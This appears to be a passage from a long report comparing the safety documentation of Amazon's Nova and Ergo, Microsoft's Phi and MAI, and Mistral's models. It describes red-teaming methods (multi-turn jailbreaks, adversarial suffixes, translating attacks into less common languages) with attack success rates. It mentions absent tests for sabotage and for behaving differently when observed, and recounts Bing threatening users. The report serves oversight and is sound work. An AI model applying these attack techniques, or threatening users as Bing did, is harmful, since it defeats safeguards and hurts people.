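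The cyber result is also more striking than it sounds, because the 7.5% improvement Krishna and colleagues describe is in percentage points. Without guidance, Lite solved four of the 40 puzzles, four times as many as each of the earlier models. With guidance, it solved six, up from three. The numbers are small and most of the gains were on easy puzzles, so this isn't evidence of dangerous hacking ability.

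The biology scores are puzzling because Lite and Premier were within two points of each other on all four tests in the table, even though Lite is far better at general reasoning. In Amazon's launch report, Lite scored 79.6% on GPQA Diamond to Premier's 56.9%, and 91% to 17.3% on a mathematics competition. The biology tests may depend more on memorised facts than on reasoning, or Amazon may have removed dangerous material from the training data. Refusals could also be holding Lite's scores down. Results from a version of Lite without refusals would have helped to settle the question, but the evaluation doesn't include any.

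The method did improve in other ways. Amazon's security staff tested Lite on practice networks modeled on those of real companies, first on its own, then with extra context, and finally with a person working alongside it. They reported only a marginal benefit in cloud security. For weapons, Nemesys replaced the 120 prompts with an uplift study of nearly 800 participants, which is very large for this kind of research.

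Nemesys placed Lite below the overall weapons threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Safety evaluations should lead to fixes like these, and Amazon deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome result.

But Krishna and colleagues give the study of Lite only one paragraph. They don't report how many people worked without the model, how long they had, or how much better the others did, so readers can't check the result. They also don't say whether anyone tested the stronger filters. Anthropic, by comparison, published the size of the effect in its study of Claude Opus 4, and the much smaller Nemesys study of Premier included enough figures for readers to check the arithmetic.

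The conclusion that Lite "does not enable material uplift for weaponization" also conflicts with that finding, and it comes only a few pages after the passage on radiological weapons. Amazon may see a difference between "meaningful" and "material" uplift, but it defines neither, and its weapons threshold depends on the word "material".

The evaluation is similarly imprecise about the cyber threshold. In one place, Krishna and colleagues describe it as enabling a non-expert to find and exploit vulnerabilities, whereas the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. A model has to be more capable to help a non-expert do this, so their version would let a more dangerous model pass. Lite was probably far enough below both versions that the difference didn't matter, but it could for a stronger model.

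METR's review of Lite is easier to interpret than its review of Premier because Amazon printed METR's own statement this time. METR agreed that Lite had not crossed the threshold for AI research and said it relied mainly on results Amazon had shared. Amazon also gave METR information to rule out "severe under-elicitation", a serious failure to draw out what the model can do, and to put an upper limit on how long Amazon could have used Lite internally before release. METR did not claim to have tested the model itself, so Amazon's description of METR and Nemesys as "independent auditors" is somewhat generous.

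The Lite evaluation has no flag rates for the research simulation to compare with Premier's 32.2% and 56%, although Krishna and colleagues mention multi-agent stress tests among their methods and Amazon's launch report lists research simulations among the tests for Nova 2. The simulation had produced some of the worst results in the Premier evaluation, so readers had good reason to want the new figures. Amazon may have had an innocent reason for leaving them out, such as doubts about the AI judges, but it didn't give one.

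### Late results and missing models

Amazon published the launch report for Premier on 30 April 2025. Krishna and colleagues were still consulting sources for their evaluation on 23 June and released it in July, at least 62 days after the launch report. The evaluation of Nova 2 Lite came out on 27 January 2026, 56 days after its launch report of 2 December 2025.

The Premier launch report gave verdicts in all three domains and named Nemesys and METR as reviewers, so the delay doesn't mean that Amazon skipped testing before release. But customers didn't learn until two months later that Premier had answered most of the biology prompts it should have refused. Amazon took longer than Google, which drew criticism the same year for publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks late.

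Only Premier and Nova 2 Lite have such an evaluation. The original Sonic and five models from the first family (Pro, Lite, Micro, Canvas and Reel) appear to have none. Amazon published Pro's scores only because it used Pro as a comparison. Most of these models came out before the framework, and an image generator is unlikely to help with hacking.

The gaps in the Nova 2 family are more important. Pro, Omni and Sonic appear to have no published evaluations of their own, and Pro is the most capable of the family's four models. According to Krishna and colleagues, Amazon will publish reports on other Nova models when they become generally available, so the lack of a report on a preview version doesn't break that promise. For Nova Act, a tool that operates web pages, they offer the Lite results as indicative because Nova Act runs on a custom version of Lite. That is a reasonable starting point,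 but further training can change how a model behaves.

Here is how Amazon's Nova documents do against the nine items.

| Item | Launch-day reports | Premier and Lite evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and intended use | Mostly met | Mostly met |
| 2. Training data and compute | Barely addressed | Not addressed |
| 3. Capability scores | Met in detail | Only for risk-related tests |
| 4. Refusals and content safety | Tests named, no refusal rates | Figures for Premier on biology only |
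| 5. Dangerous capabilities and thresholds | Verdicts without scores | Mostly met, though no score is tied to a threshold |
| 6. Deception and misalignment | No results | Partly met for Premier, no results for Lite |
| 7. Outside testing | Testers named, few findings | Met for weapons and AI research, not for cyber |
| 8. Safeguards and release decision | Brief | Partly met |
| 9. Published on release day | Yes | No, about two months late |

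The two evaluations do best on item 5, the core of a system card, and worse on refusal rates, which are much easier to measure. One would expect roughly the opposite from a company doing the minimum, which suggests that Amazon has the staff and the test results to write a full system card.

### Releasing Ergo's weights

Ergo is a harder case because Amazon can't withdraw the model's weights after releasing them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that Ergo is the first model from a team Amazon assembled 11 months earlier. A different group produced the two Nova evaluations, so Amazon's experience with system cards may not carry over to Ergo's team.

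Amazon justifies releasing the weights by pointing to customers who told it they wanted control, either by running a model on their own hardware or by adapting it with their own data. That is a good business reason, but it doesn't address what someone with bad intentions could do with the same control.

The comparison table in the announcement covers 12 benchmarks, mostly of coding and office work, none of which is a dangerous-capability evaluation. FrontierML, which Amazon lists under science and machine learning, is the closest to one of the framework's domains. Ergo scored 24.5 on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, so Ergo probably could not replace human AI researchers.

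Hacking is a more realistic concern, since a model that is good at repairing software may also be good at finding flaws in it. Ergo beat Mistral's Large 4 on all seven coding tests in the table. Mistral published a score for Large 4 on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the same score for Ergo would be more informative than another coding benchmark.

The framework should apply to Ergo because Amazon calls it a "frontier" model. But many of the framework's protections depend on Amazon running the model. Amazon judged Premier safe with refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring in place, and it can filter and monitor Ergo only for customers who use it through Amazon's cloud. When Nemesys found the radiological problem with Lite, Amazon could improve its filters, although that wouldn't help with downloaded copies of Ergo.

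Some safeguards do stay with the weights. Amazon's framework includes removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse, and making it resistant to malicious fine-tuning, which is further training by someone else. This resistance is crucial for Ergo because its licence lets people fine-tune and modify the model, and someone planning an attack would hardly be put off by licence terms anyway. The Amazon model page lists the licence as the company's own, and *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as more generous than its name suggests, though not open source.

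A convincing evaluation of Ergo would therefore test the model with its refusals removed and again after hostile fine-tuning. Neither Nova evaluation reports such tests, so Amazon would need to do more than repeat that procedure.

One can reasonably argue that Ergo adds little danger because people can already download a better model. Cornelißen notes that Artificial Analysis gave Ergo 38 points on its general index, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and hacking seem to allow for this argument, because they count only help beyond what is publicly available. But under such thresholds, every open release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of developers could each add a little capability and truthfully report that their own model made no material difference.

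Timing also matters more for Ergo than for Nova. If Amazon takes as long to publish an evaluation as it did with Nova 2 Lite, the evaluation will appear around 26 January 2027, when people will have had eight weeks to download the model.

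## Why do Microsoft's Phi and MAI models come with such different documents?

The documents differ in large part because Microsoft writes about Phi for researchers who want to study or adapt a small model, and about MAI for companies deciding whether to rent one. Phi began in Microsoft's research division, and its main releases since 2024 have come with a technical report and a model card on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. MAI comes from Microsoft AI, the division behind the company's consumer chatbot. Its documents range from a blog post in August 2025 to a paper of more than 100 pages in June 2026.

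Neither family has a full system card. This is easy to defend for most Phi models but harder for MAI, because Microsoft has promised to publish a risk classification for its frontier models, and its most detailed MAI documents don't include one.

### Research papers for small models

Phi-3-mini came out in April 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) is mostly about training data. The researchers filtered web pages heavily and added synthetic text written by larger models, to find out how good a small model could become. In December 2024 they went further with Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and learned partly from text that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated. In April 2025 they trained Phi-4 on worked solutions from another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to make the Phi-4 reasoning models. The reports read like research papers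 because the training method was the main thing that was new in each case.

The Hugging Face cards are short and practical. According to Phi-4's card, Microsoft trained the model on 9.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), using 1,920 Nvidia H100 processors for 21 days. That is about 970,000 processor-hours. Leading labs rarely publish enough detail for readers to calculate this figure for their own models. Phi-4's card doesn't name the training datasets.

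It also warns developers about specific weaknesses. Most of the code in the training data is Python and uses a handful of common packages, so developers should check code in other languages or with other packages by hand. They should also assess the model themselves before using it for decisions about someone's legal status or access to resources. Model cards were invented to give this kind of advice, and it suits a model that outside developers will build into products Microsoft never sees.

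### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft's most useful safety document for Phi is a separate paper, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), by Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues. It describes a "break-fix" cycle that the team repeated several times before release.

1. The team collects safety data. Some of it comes from public datasets, which the team modifies, and some consists of new examples aimed at known weaknesses.
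2. It trains the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples so that the model doesn't become safe but useless. The model first imitates good answers and then learns to prefer the better of two answers.
3. It runs automated safety tests and picks the most promising version.
4. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group separate from the developers, attacks that version. Its members play an unskilled user who simply asks for something harmful, and a more skilled one who disguises the request or works up to it over several turns.
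5. The team sorts the failures into types and writes new training data for each, which starts the next round.

The cycle is sensible and resembles how software companies fix security bugs. As in security, though, a team can only fix the flaws somebody finds, so a model trained to resist known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

The Phi reports give every model's results on a set of simulated conversations in which GPT-4 played the user and graded the answers. Lower scores are better in every row.

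| Share of harmful responses | Phi-2 | Phi-3-mini | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 15.0% | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| Continuing a harmful text | 2.9% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Summarising a harmful text | 14.4% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Reproducing protected material such as songs and news | 24.0% | 24.0% | 12.1% |

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, improved steadily. But Phi-4 was about five times as likely as Phi-3-mini to continue a harmful text, and slightly more likely than Phi-2. Repeated rounds of fixes therefore don't guarantee improvement on every measure. Microsoft published these results, while Amazon published no comparable ones for any Nova model at launch.

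Phi-4's red team spent two weeks attacking the model. It also tried adversarial suffixes, which are gibberish-like strings, found by computer search, that can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Suffixes that worked on a Phi-3 model did not work on Phi-4. This is mildly reassuring, but anyone can download Phi-4, so an attacker could run the search on it directly. Microsoft acknowledged that broader red-teaming was still needed.

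Microsoft has since used the break-fix cycle in the MAI family too. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2 Model Card*, the same red team attacked that image generator before and after the developers added safeguards, covering eight categories of harm.

### What a small open model leaves blank

The Phi-3 and Phi-4 reports omit several of the nine items that make up a good system card. They give no results for deception or for dangerous capabilities measured against a threshold. The red team is independent of the developers but part of Microsoft, so its work doesn't count as outside testing. The reports also give no argument that it was safe to release weights that nobody can take back.

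For Phi-3-mini this is reasonable. Larger and more capable open models were already available, so someone planning an attack had little reason to pick a model small enough to run on a phone. An uplift study would have been expensive and would have only confirmed the expected result.

The case is weaker for the later models, because parameter count is a poor guide to ability. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Phi-4 scored 56.1%, Phi-4-reasoning scored 65.8% and Amazon's Nova Premier scored 57.1%. Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning on 30 April 2025, the same day Amazon published its launch report on Premier. Amazon then tested whether Premier could help with biological weapons and hired outside experts to grade the answers. Microsoft gave away the weights of Phi-4-reasoning, a small model that scored higher than Premier on the science questions, without publishing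 any similar testing.

GPQA doesn't measure the practical skills needed to build a weapon, and a small model probably remembers fewer obscure facts. Still, Microsoft could have checked in a few hours by running WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, on a model this size. A sensible standard for small open models would drop the uplift study and keep the quick tests, run once with refusals in place and once without them. If the scores are low, the developer can make a good case for release in one paragraph.

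### From a leaderboard to a 100-page paper

The MAI family started with far less documentation. Microsoft AI introduced its first large language model, MAI-1-preview, on 28 August 2025 in *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025), a post that also covered a voice model. Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft’s New AI Models Add More Naturalistic Speech to Copilot*, reported that the public could try MAI-1-preview on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one.

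Microsoft disclosed that it had trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100 processors. Çelebi (2025), in *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*, reported that the model ranked 13th on LMArena. It had dropped to 15th by the time PromptHub published its *Overview of Microsoft's MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-1-preview*, which called Microsoft's lack of published benchmarks unusual. There seems to have been no model card or safety report either. A preview can excuse thin documentation for a while, but members of the public were already using this one, and Microsoft's framework for severe risks was six months old.

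The next major text model came with a very different document. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is a technical paper about a reasoning model with roughly a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active for any given token. It is probably the most open document about training data and compute that any of the four companies has published for a large proprietary model. It reports that most of the training used 8,192 processors and that the main training run used 30 trillion tokens, and it gives the split of those tokens between code (54.6%), science, mathematics, books and the web. The appendices explain how Microsoft filtered each source.

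Microsoft did not publish the full list of MAI's datasets or suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. MAI's main training run used no text generated by language models, and Microsoft tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. Phi's researchers, by contrast, had credited synthetic data for their models' success. MAI's developers wanted to show that they had built their model without relying on anyone else's, which is understandable because Microsoft is trying to depend less on OpenAI.

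The model also has a card, and it is surprisingly poor. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* opens with the advantages, including unified billing, of buying models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Six of its fields contain only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information". These fields include the acceptable use policy, the supported languages and the output format, which for this model is text.

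That sentence makes sense for models in the catalogue that come from other companies, some of which haven't filled in the form, but here the provider is Microsoft itself. The most likely explanation is that someone filled in the standard Azure template quickly and assumed that anyone interested would read the paper.

But the card and the paper also give different training cut-offs, meaning the date of the newest material in the training data. The card gives July 2025, while the paper gives June 2025 for public code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for PDFs and March 2026 for books and journals. The error is small, but the main purpose of a model card is to report facts like this accurately.

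Microsoft's marketing is also less precise than its paper. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reported that users preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. The paper shows that the margin was narrow, with MAI-Thinking-1 winning 49% of the comparisons and losing 45%. The model lost to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by 52% to 43%, a result the launch post leaves out. These are Microsoft's own tests, and there were no independent evaluations of the model when *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* covered the release.

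### How Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1

The paper devotes several chapters and an appendix to safety, and much of the material is good. For example, it explains how the developers combined safety with helpfulness in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Part of the score came from a reward model, a second AI trained to predict which answers people like. The developers found that it had given at least 3 on its five-point scale to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policies. Averaging quality and safety would have rewarded well-written harmful answers, so the developers gave any answer that a safety judge flagged the lowest possible score, however good it was otherwise.

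Microsoft also measured unnecessary refusals, in line with the launch post's statement that models must not turn down legitimate requests "under the guise of safety and compliance". The paper plots both kinds of error for eight categories of harm. MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Sonnet 4.6 in five of them, with some of the largest gains on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, summarizes this as "stronger safety on sensitive content without sacrificing helpfulness", which somewhat overstates a lead in five of eight categories.

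For jailbreaks, the developers turned 2,500 harmful scenarios into about 9,500 prompts and sorted them by how much work an attacker would need to do.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step disguises | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several techniques combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

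MAI-Thinking-1 is about as robust as its rivals here, and perhaps slightly more robust than the comparison suggests, since the other three models' figures include any filters their developers add. The bottom row is still worrying, because a persistent attacker succeeds between a quarter and a third of the time, depending on the model. This makes it more important to know what MAI-Thinking-1 could do for such an attacker, but the paper doesn't include that information. Microsoft considered structured dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift studies "out of scope for this release".

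Microsoft says plainly what it left out, whereas readers of the first Nova reports had to work out what was missing. But the omission is odd for a model that Microsoft calls its flagship and compares with Claude Opus, and the paper gives no reason for it. The test on weapons topics doesn't fill the gap, because it measures refusals rather than knowledge.

The red-teaming has a similar gap, because Microsoft's testers did not test what happens when the model uses tools. Over fifteen rounds, they worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas, mostly in English, with five to ten turns of conversation each. Microsoft sells MAI-Thinking-1 for agentic coding, in which it edits files and runs programs on its own, so the testers skipped the setting where a failure could do the most direct damage. Separate work by the AI Red Team and outside firms did cover code and misuse in cyberattacks,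 but the paper includes little about what they found and doesn't name the firms.

Some of the results are also hard to interpret. Across the priority categories, the success rate of the attacks fell by roughly 22% between the first tests and the final version. For jailbreaks it fell by 44%, and for mental health by 20%. Without the starting rates, readers can tell how much the developers improved the model but not how safe it ended up. A fall of 22% could mean from 50% to 39%, or from 5% to about 4%.

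Microsoft described specific problems that the outside testers and the AI Red Team found. The model gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. The developers translated successful English attacks into those languages and trained the model on the translations. This closed much of the gap, although Microsoft accepts that less common languages need more work.

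In an appendix, Microsoft explains how it decides whether a version is safe enough to become a release candidate. Each candidate has to pass a set of safety tests without doing worse than the last accepted release. The developers plot how safety trades off against helpfulness and quality for all the versions they trained in that cycle, and find the point where extra safety starts to reduce the other two a lot. They set the pass mark relative to that curve rather than at a fixed number, "so the bar tracks what is currently achievable".

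This is a clever form of quality control. It keeps developers under pressure to improve, and the rule against getting worse stops the standard from slipping much. But it doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. The best version a developer can train will pass even if it is too dangerous, which a fixed threshold in a safety framework would prevent.

The paper includes little testing for misaligned behaviour. It reports two public tests under honesty, one on popular misconceptions and one on factual errors in long answers, and MAI-Thinking-1 matches Sonnet 4.6 on both. These tests measure whether a model is accurate, not whether it would deceive someone. The evaluation chapters have no tests for sabotage, cheating on tasks or behaving differently when observed, all of which are now standard at the leading labs.

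### The cyber model's card

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), a July model card, is only a few pages long but comes much closer to a system card. The model is small, with 5 billion active parameters, and finds and fixes security flaws inside a Microsoft product code-named MDASH. Microsoft acknowledges in the card that the same skills would help an attacker, so it offers the model only to vetted customers and only inside MDASH. It also trained the model to forget material on subjects unrelated to defending computers, such as weapons.

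The card describes a four-part assessment. The AI Red Team first ran benchmarks on warning signs such as writing malware and building complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It then used an automated system that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations. Next, Microsoft's security experts tried to draw out the model's full abilities by hand, including in realistic workflows. Finally, an outside organisation did its own assessment and reported "no critical-severity findings".

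This is a proper dangerous-capability evaluation, and some of the scores are public. The model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which involves exploiting real flaws in web applications, and zero in all three ExploitGym categories (operating system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers).

Those zeros may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, because Microsoft tested the release version, which had been trained not to carry out offensive tasks. Microsoft's experts presumably learned more when they tried to elicit the model's full abilities, but the card gives no results from that work and no success rate for the million-conversation exercise. A tester Microsoft didn't name reported "no critical-severity findings", which doesn't rule out any number of serious findings below that level.

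| Item | Phi-4 | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and intended use | Met | Partly met, with gaps in the card | Met |
| 2. Training data and compute | Compute met, data in outline | Mostly met | Data in a separate summary |
| 3. Capability scores | Met in detail | Met in detail | Met |
| 4. Refusals and content safety | Partly met | Met, including unnecessary refusals | Described, no figures |
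| 5. Dangerous capabilities and thresholds | Not addressed | Declared out of scope | Cyber scores, no threshold |
| 6. Deception and misalignment | Not addressed | Accuracy tests only | Not addressed |
| 7. Outside testing | Internal red team | Unnamed firms, some findings | Unnamed firm, one-line result |
| 8. Safeguards and release decision | Brief | Safeguards explained, decision partly | Mostly met |
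| 9. Published on release day | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |

Microsoft does better than Amazon on timing. The MAI-Thinking-1 paper came out in early June, when only selected customers had access to the model, and the public preview followed in August.

Documentation is uneven across the rest of the MAI family. The coding and image models have cards in a fuller format than MAI-Thinking-1's. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the developer's legal representative in Europe, the training dates and a link to a data summary. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers the successor model, and *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) follow the same pattern. But systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* found no card or detailed specification for MAI-Vision-1 by July 2026, nine months after Microsoft had announced it.

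Availability in the European Union helps to explain the pattern. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) shows that the coding model went on sale in the EU on 2 June 2026, and it lists MAI-Thinking-1, on which that model depends, as "coming soon to the EU". MAI-Code-1-Flash had complete documentation from its first day on the EU market, while the card for MAI-Thinking-1, the flagship, had six empty fields, including the one for the public data summary.

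### A framework without published results

Microsoft's plan for severe risks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is much better organised than the company's model cards. It traces its origin to the Seoul commitments. The first version appeared in February 2025 and covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. A revision in February 2026 added loss of control and harmful manipulation, though Microsoft is still working out how to test for these two and has set no levels for them.

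For the other three, a model is rated low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its normal rules. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must first add safeguards that bring the risk down to medium, and it has promised to pause development and deployment if it can't.

| Capability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Some help for a PhD-level expert with a known threat | Meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for someone with a science education with a known one | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or far lower barriers for an unskilled person |
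| Offensive cyber operations | Partly automates separate steps for a low-skilled attacker | Meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks for people of low to medium skill | Lets a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or an expert defeat hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Software tasks worth a few hours, with human help on complex errors | Several days of general work, or most coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost |

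These levels are more useful than Amazon's single thresholds. Amazon's threshold for AI research is about where Microsoft's critical level begins, so a model could reach Microsoft's high level for autonomy long before Amazon's framework required anything.

Microsoft first screens models on "leading indicators", which are scores on general benchmarks of reasoning, planning and software engineering. Only models that score very well get the deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out everything a model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. This screening saves money on models that are clearly too weak to matter, and it is the best justification for leaving Phi out.

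Since the 2026 revision, Microsoft has based its choice of which models to screen on the law. It screens any model that counts as a frontier model under legislation such as the EU's AI Act or the California and New York statutes. It also screens models that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

These laws rely largely on training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the two American states set their thresholds at 10^26. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10^24 operations before reinforcement learning, just under the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning used thousands of processors, so the total could be over 10^25,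 but it is probably well short of 10^26.

Microsoft's flagship may therefore have fallen outside Microsoft's framework, or only just inside it. This would explain why dangerous-capability tests were out of scope, but it would conflict with the framework's introduction, which describes a system for monitoring "Microsoft's most capable AI models". In June 2026, no publicly documented Microsoft text model appears to have been more capable than the flagship.

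MAI-Cyber-1-Flash exposes a different flaw in the entry rules. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) traces the model back through the coding model to MAI-Thinking-1. A small, specialised descendant can easily stay below every compute threshold and get ordinary scores on general reasoning, while being unusually good at the one capability that makes it dangerous. Microsoft clearly saw the problem, since it tested the model for cyber capabilities anyway, but the entry rules would not necessarily have required those tests.

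In the framework, Microsoft also promises to publish information on a model's capabilities and evaluations, and says that "the model's risk classification will be shared publicly", subject to security and commercial confidentiality. This is more specific than anything Amazon promised. Yet neither the MAI-Thinking-1 card nor the safety chapters of its paper include a rating for any of the five capabilities. The card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has no rating for offensive cyber operations, even though Microsoft ran four rounds of tests on that capability.

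The missing classifications may have an innocent explanation, since Microsoft had none to publish if neither model was legally a frontier model. But it could have explained this in a sentence, such as "we screened this model and it did not need a deeper assessment" or "this model is outside the framework because we trained it with too little compute". Readers could have disagreed with either statement. Without one, they can't tell whether Microsoft applied its framework, found it didn't apply, or forgot about it.

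The question has become more urgent since Microsoft AI released seven more models on 17 November 2026. It claims that one of them, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, at less than 2% of the cost per task. It also says MAI Code 2 comes within a few percent of the best coding models. If so, MAI Code 2 might well reach the framework's high level for autonomy, which requires only that a model can do most coding tasks as well as an expert. Microsoft's announcement is about quality and price, but a risk rating for these two models would test the framework much better than anything the company has published so far.

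### Living on OpenAI's documents

Microsoft started this late partly because for years it didn't need to write system cards. Its most capable products ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI wrote the cards. Microsoft added "transparency notes" for its own services, which describe what a service is for and where it might fail. To find out whether the underlying model could help with a weapon, readers had to go to OpenAI's system cards.

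This division of labour was sensible, and still is for models that Microsoft only resells, because a second company repeating the same expensive tests would add little. But the arrangement had a weakness from the beginning, because people could use a model before they could read about its risks. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that ran on an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card five weeks later, on 14 March. By then Bing had threatened some users and declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter, and Microsoft had responded by limiting each conversation to five turns. Even an earlier card would have described OpenAI's version of the model, with OpenAI's instructions and safeguards, rather than how the model behaved inside Bing.

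MDASH, which combines Microsoft's cybersecurity model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, raises the same difficulty. In July, The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* reported that Microsoft's model handles 90% of the tasks and passes the hardest ones to GPT-5.4. Microsoft advertises their combined score of about 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. The exploitation scores in Microsoft's card, however, are for its own model working alone. Microsoft notes that the model may do better inside MDASH but gives no figures for that on those benchmarks. As a result, neither company's documents fully cover the combination, which is more capable than either model alone.

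Microsoft also reports on safety in its annual Responsible AI Transparency Report. It published the first in May 2024, after promising one in its voluntary commitments to the White House. The report covers the whole company, including how Microsoft reviews sensitive uses of AI, trains its staff, and builds tools to help customers test and filter models. In the first edition, Microsoft reported having 30 such tools and more than 400 people working on responsible AI.

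Reporting at this level has some value because many failures depend more on the product than the model, as Bing showed, and Microsoft has hundreds of products. Readers also learn whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a launch, which is hard to judge from benchmark scores. Companies that write careful system cards don't always explain this well.

But a corporate report can't replace a document about a particular model. It appears once a year, so a business that wanted to use MAI-Thinking-1 in August 2026 couldn't wait for the next one. It also describes procedures rather than each model's results, and two models can go through the same process with opposite results. A company could double its responsible AI staff and still release a model that it hadn't tested for biological risks. Microsoft seems to accept this, because it promises in its framework to classify each model.

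Microsoft's annual report could include a table of every model the company built that year, whether the framework applied to it, and what rating it received. The table would take perhaps two pages. It would cover the models that have no card, and it would show whether Microsoft had ever rated a model high-risk under the framework or had never used the framework.

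## What does Mistral publish about its models, and what is missing?

Mistral has published cyber scores and a refusal rate for Large 4, its largest model, but apparently no safety framework, so outsiders can't tell what result would have led it to hold back the release. Microsoft, by contrast, has a detailed framework but has published almost no ratings under it. Mistral also seems to have published nothing on whether Large 4 could help someone make a biological weapon, or on how reliably it still refuses after retraining.

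### Where the documents are

Mistral spreads information about its models across launch posts, developer documentation, Hugging Face model cards, occasional research papers and a legal portal, without one main document for each model. Most of these pages are for people who have already decided to use a model and want to know how to run it.

For example, Mistral's (2025) documentation page for Large 3, its open-weight flagship of December 2025, gives the parameter counts (675 billion total, 41 billion active), the length of text the model can handle, and a notice that Large 4 replaced it on 31 October 2026. Mistral's card on Hugging Face has commands for starting the model on a server, along with sample code that includes an image test introduced with "Let's see if Mistral Large 3 knows when to pick a fight". This documentation is friendly and useful to engineers.

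Nvidia also hosts Mistral Large 3 and wrote its own card for it. Nvidia's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025) includes five benchmarks for the base model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored higher on three of them. The card lists three limitations: dedicated reasoning models can beat Large 3 at strict reasoning, models built for images can beat it at vision, and its size makes it awkward to deploy. These disclosures are candid, but they are all about performance. The card's four fields on training data each contain only the word "Undisclosed".

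The card includes no safety results either. Nvidia advises developers to work with their own teams on "unforeseen product misuse", which is reasonable, but developers could follow that advice much more easily if they had test results from the company that built the model.

Nvidia probably had no information to put in the data fields. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which covers the earlier Medium 3, quotes Mistral's help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Mistral also keeps its training code private, even for models whose weights it gives away. This makes commercial sense because customers can use a model's weights without the training data and methods, which would help a competitor build a model.

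The legal portal is the most promising place to look for documentation. Mistral's *Welcome to our Legal Center* puts "transparency, trust, and clarity" at the core of the company's relationship with its users. In its entry for Large 3, Mistral gives release dates, classifies the model as general-purpose AI (a category in EU law) and offers a download labelled "Last documentation (zip)" (presumably meaning "latest").

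The entry doesn't describe what is in the file. It is most likely the standard form from the EU's code of practice for AI developers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, that form covers licensing, technical specifications, uses, datasets, computing power and energy. The code requires developers to show the form to regulators and downstream users on request but only encourages them to publish it, so a public download would go beyond the minimum. Judging by those subjects, though, even a complete form would mostly help with the first two of the nine items on the system-card checklist, identity and training, and would tell readers little about dangerous capabilities.

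Mistral has published even less about Medium 3.5 (29 April 2026). Its portal lists the model under the Medium 3.0 family, with dates and a classification but apparently no file to download. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker, extracted details about prices, the licence and points of access from the model card, though it could have missed a safety section. There is no sign that Mistral published refusal rates, dangerous-capability evaluations, tests for deception, outside safety findings or a reasoned release decision for this model. If it didn't, items 4 to 8 are blank.

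### Three weeks between preview and weights

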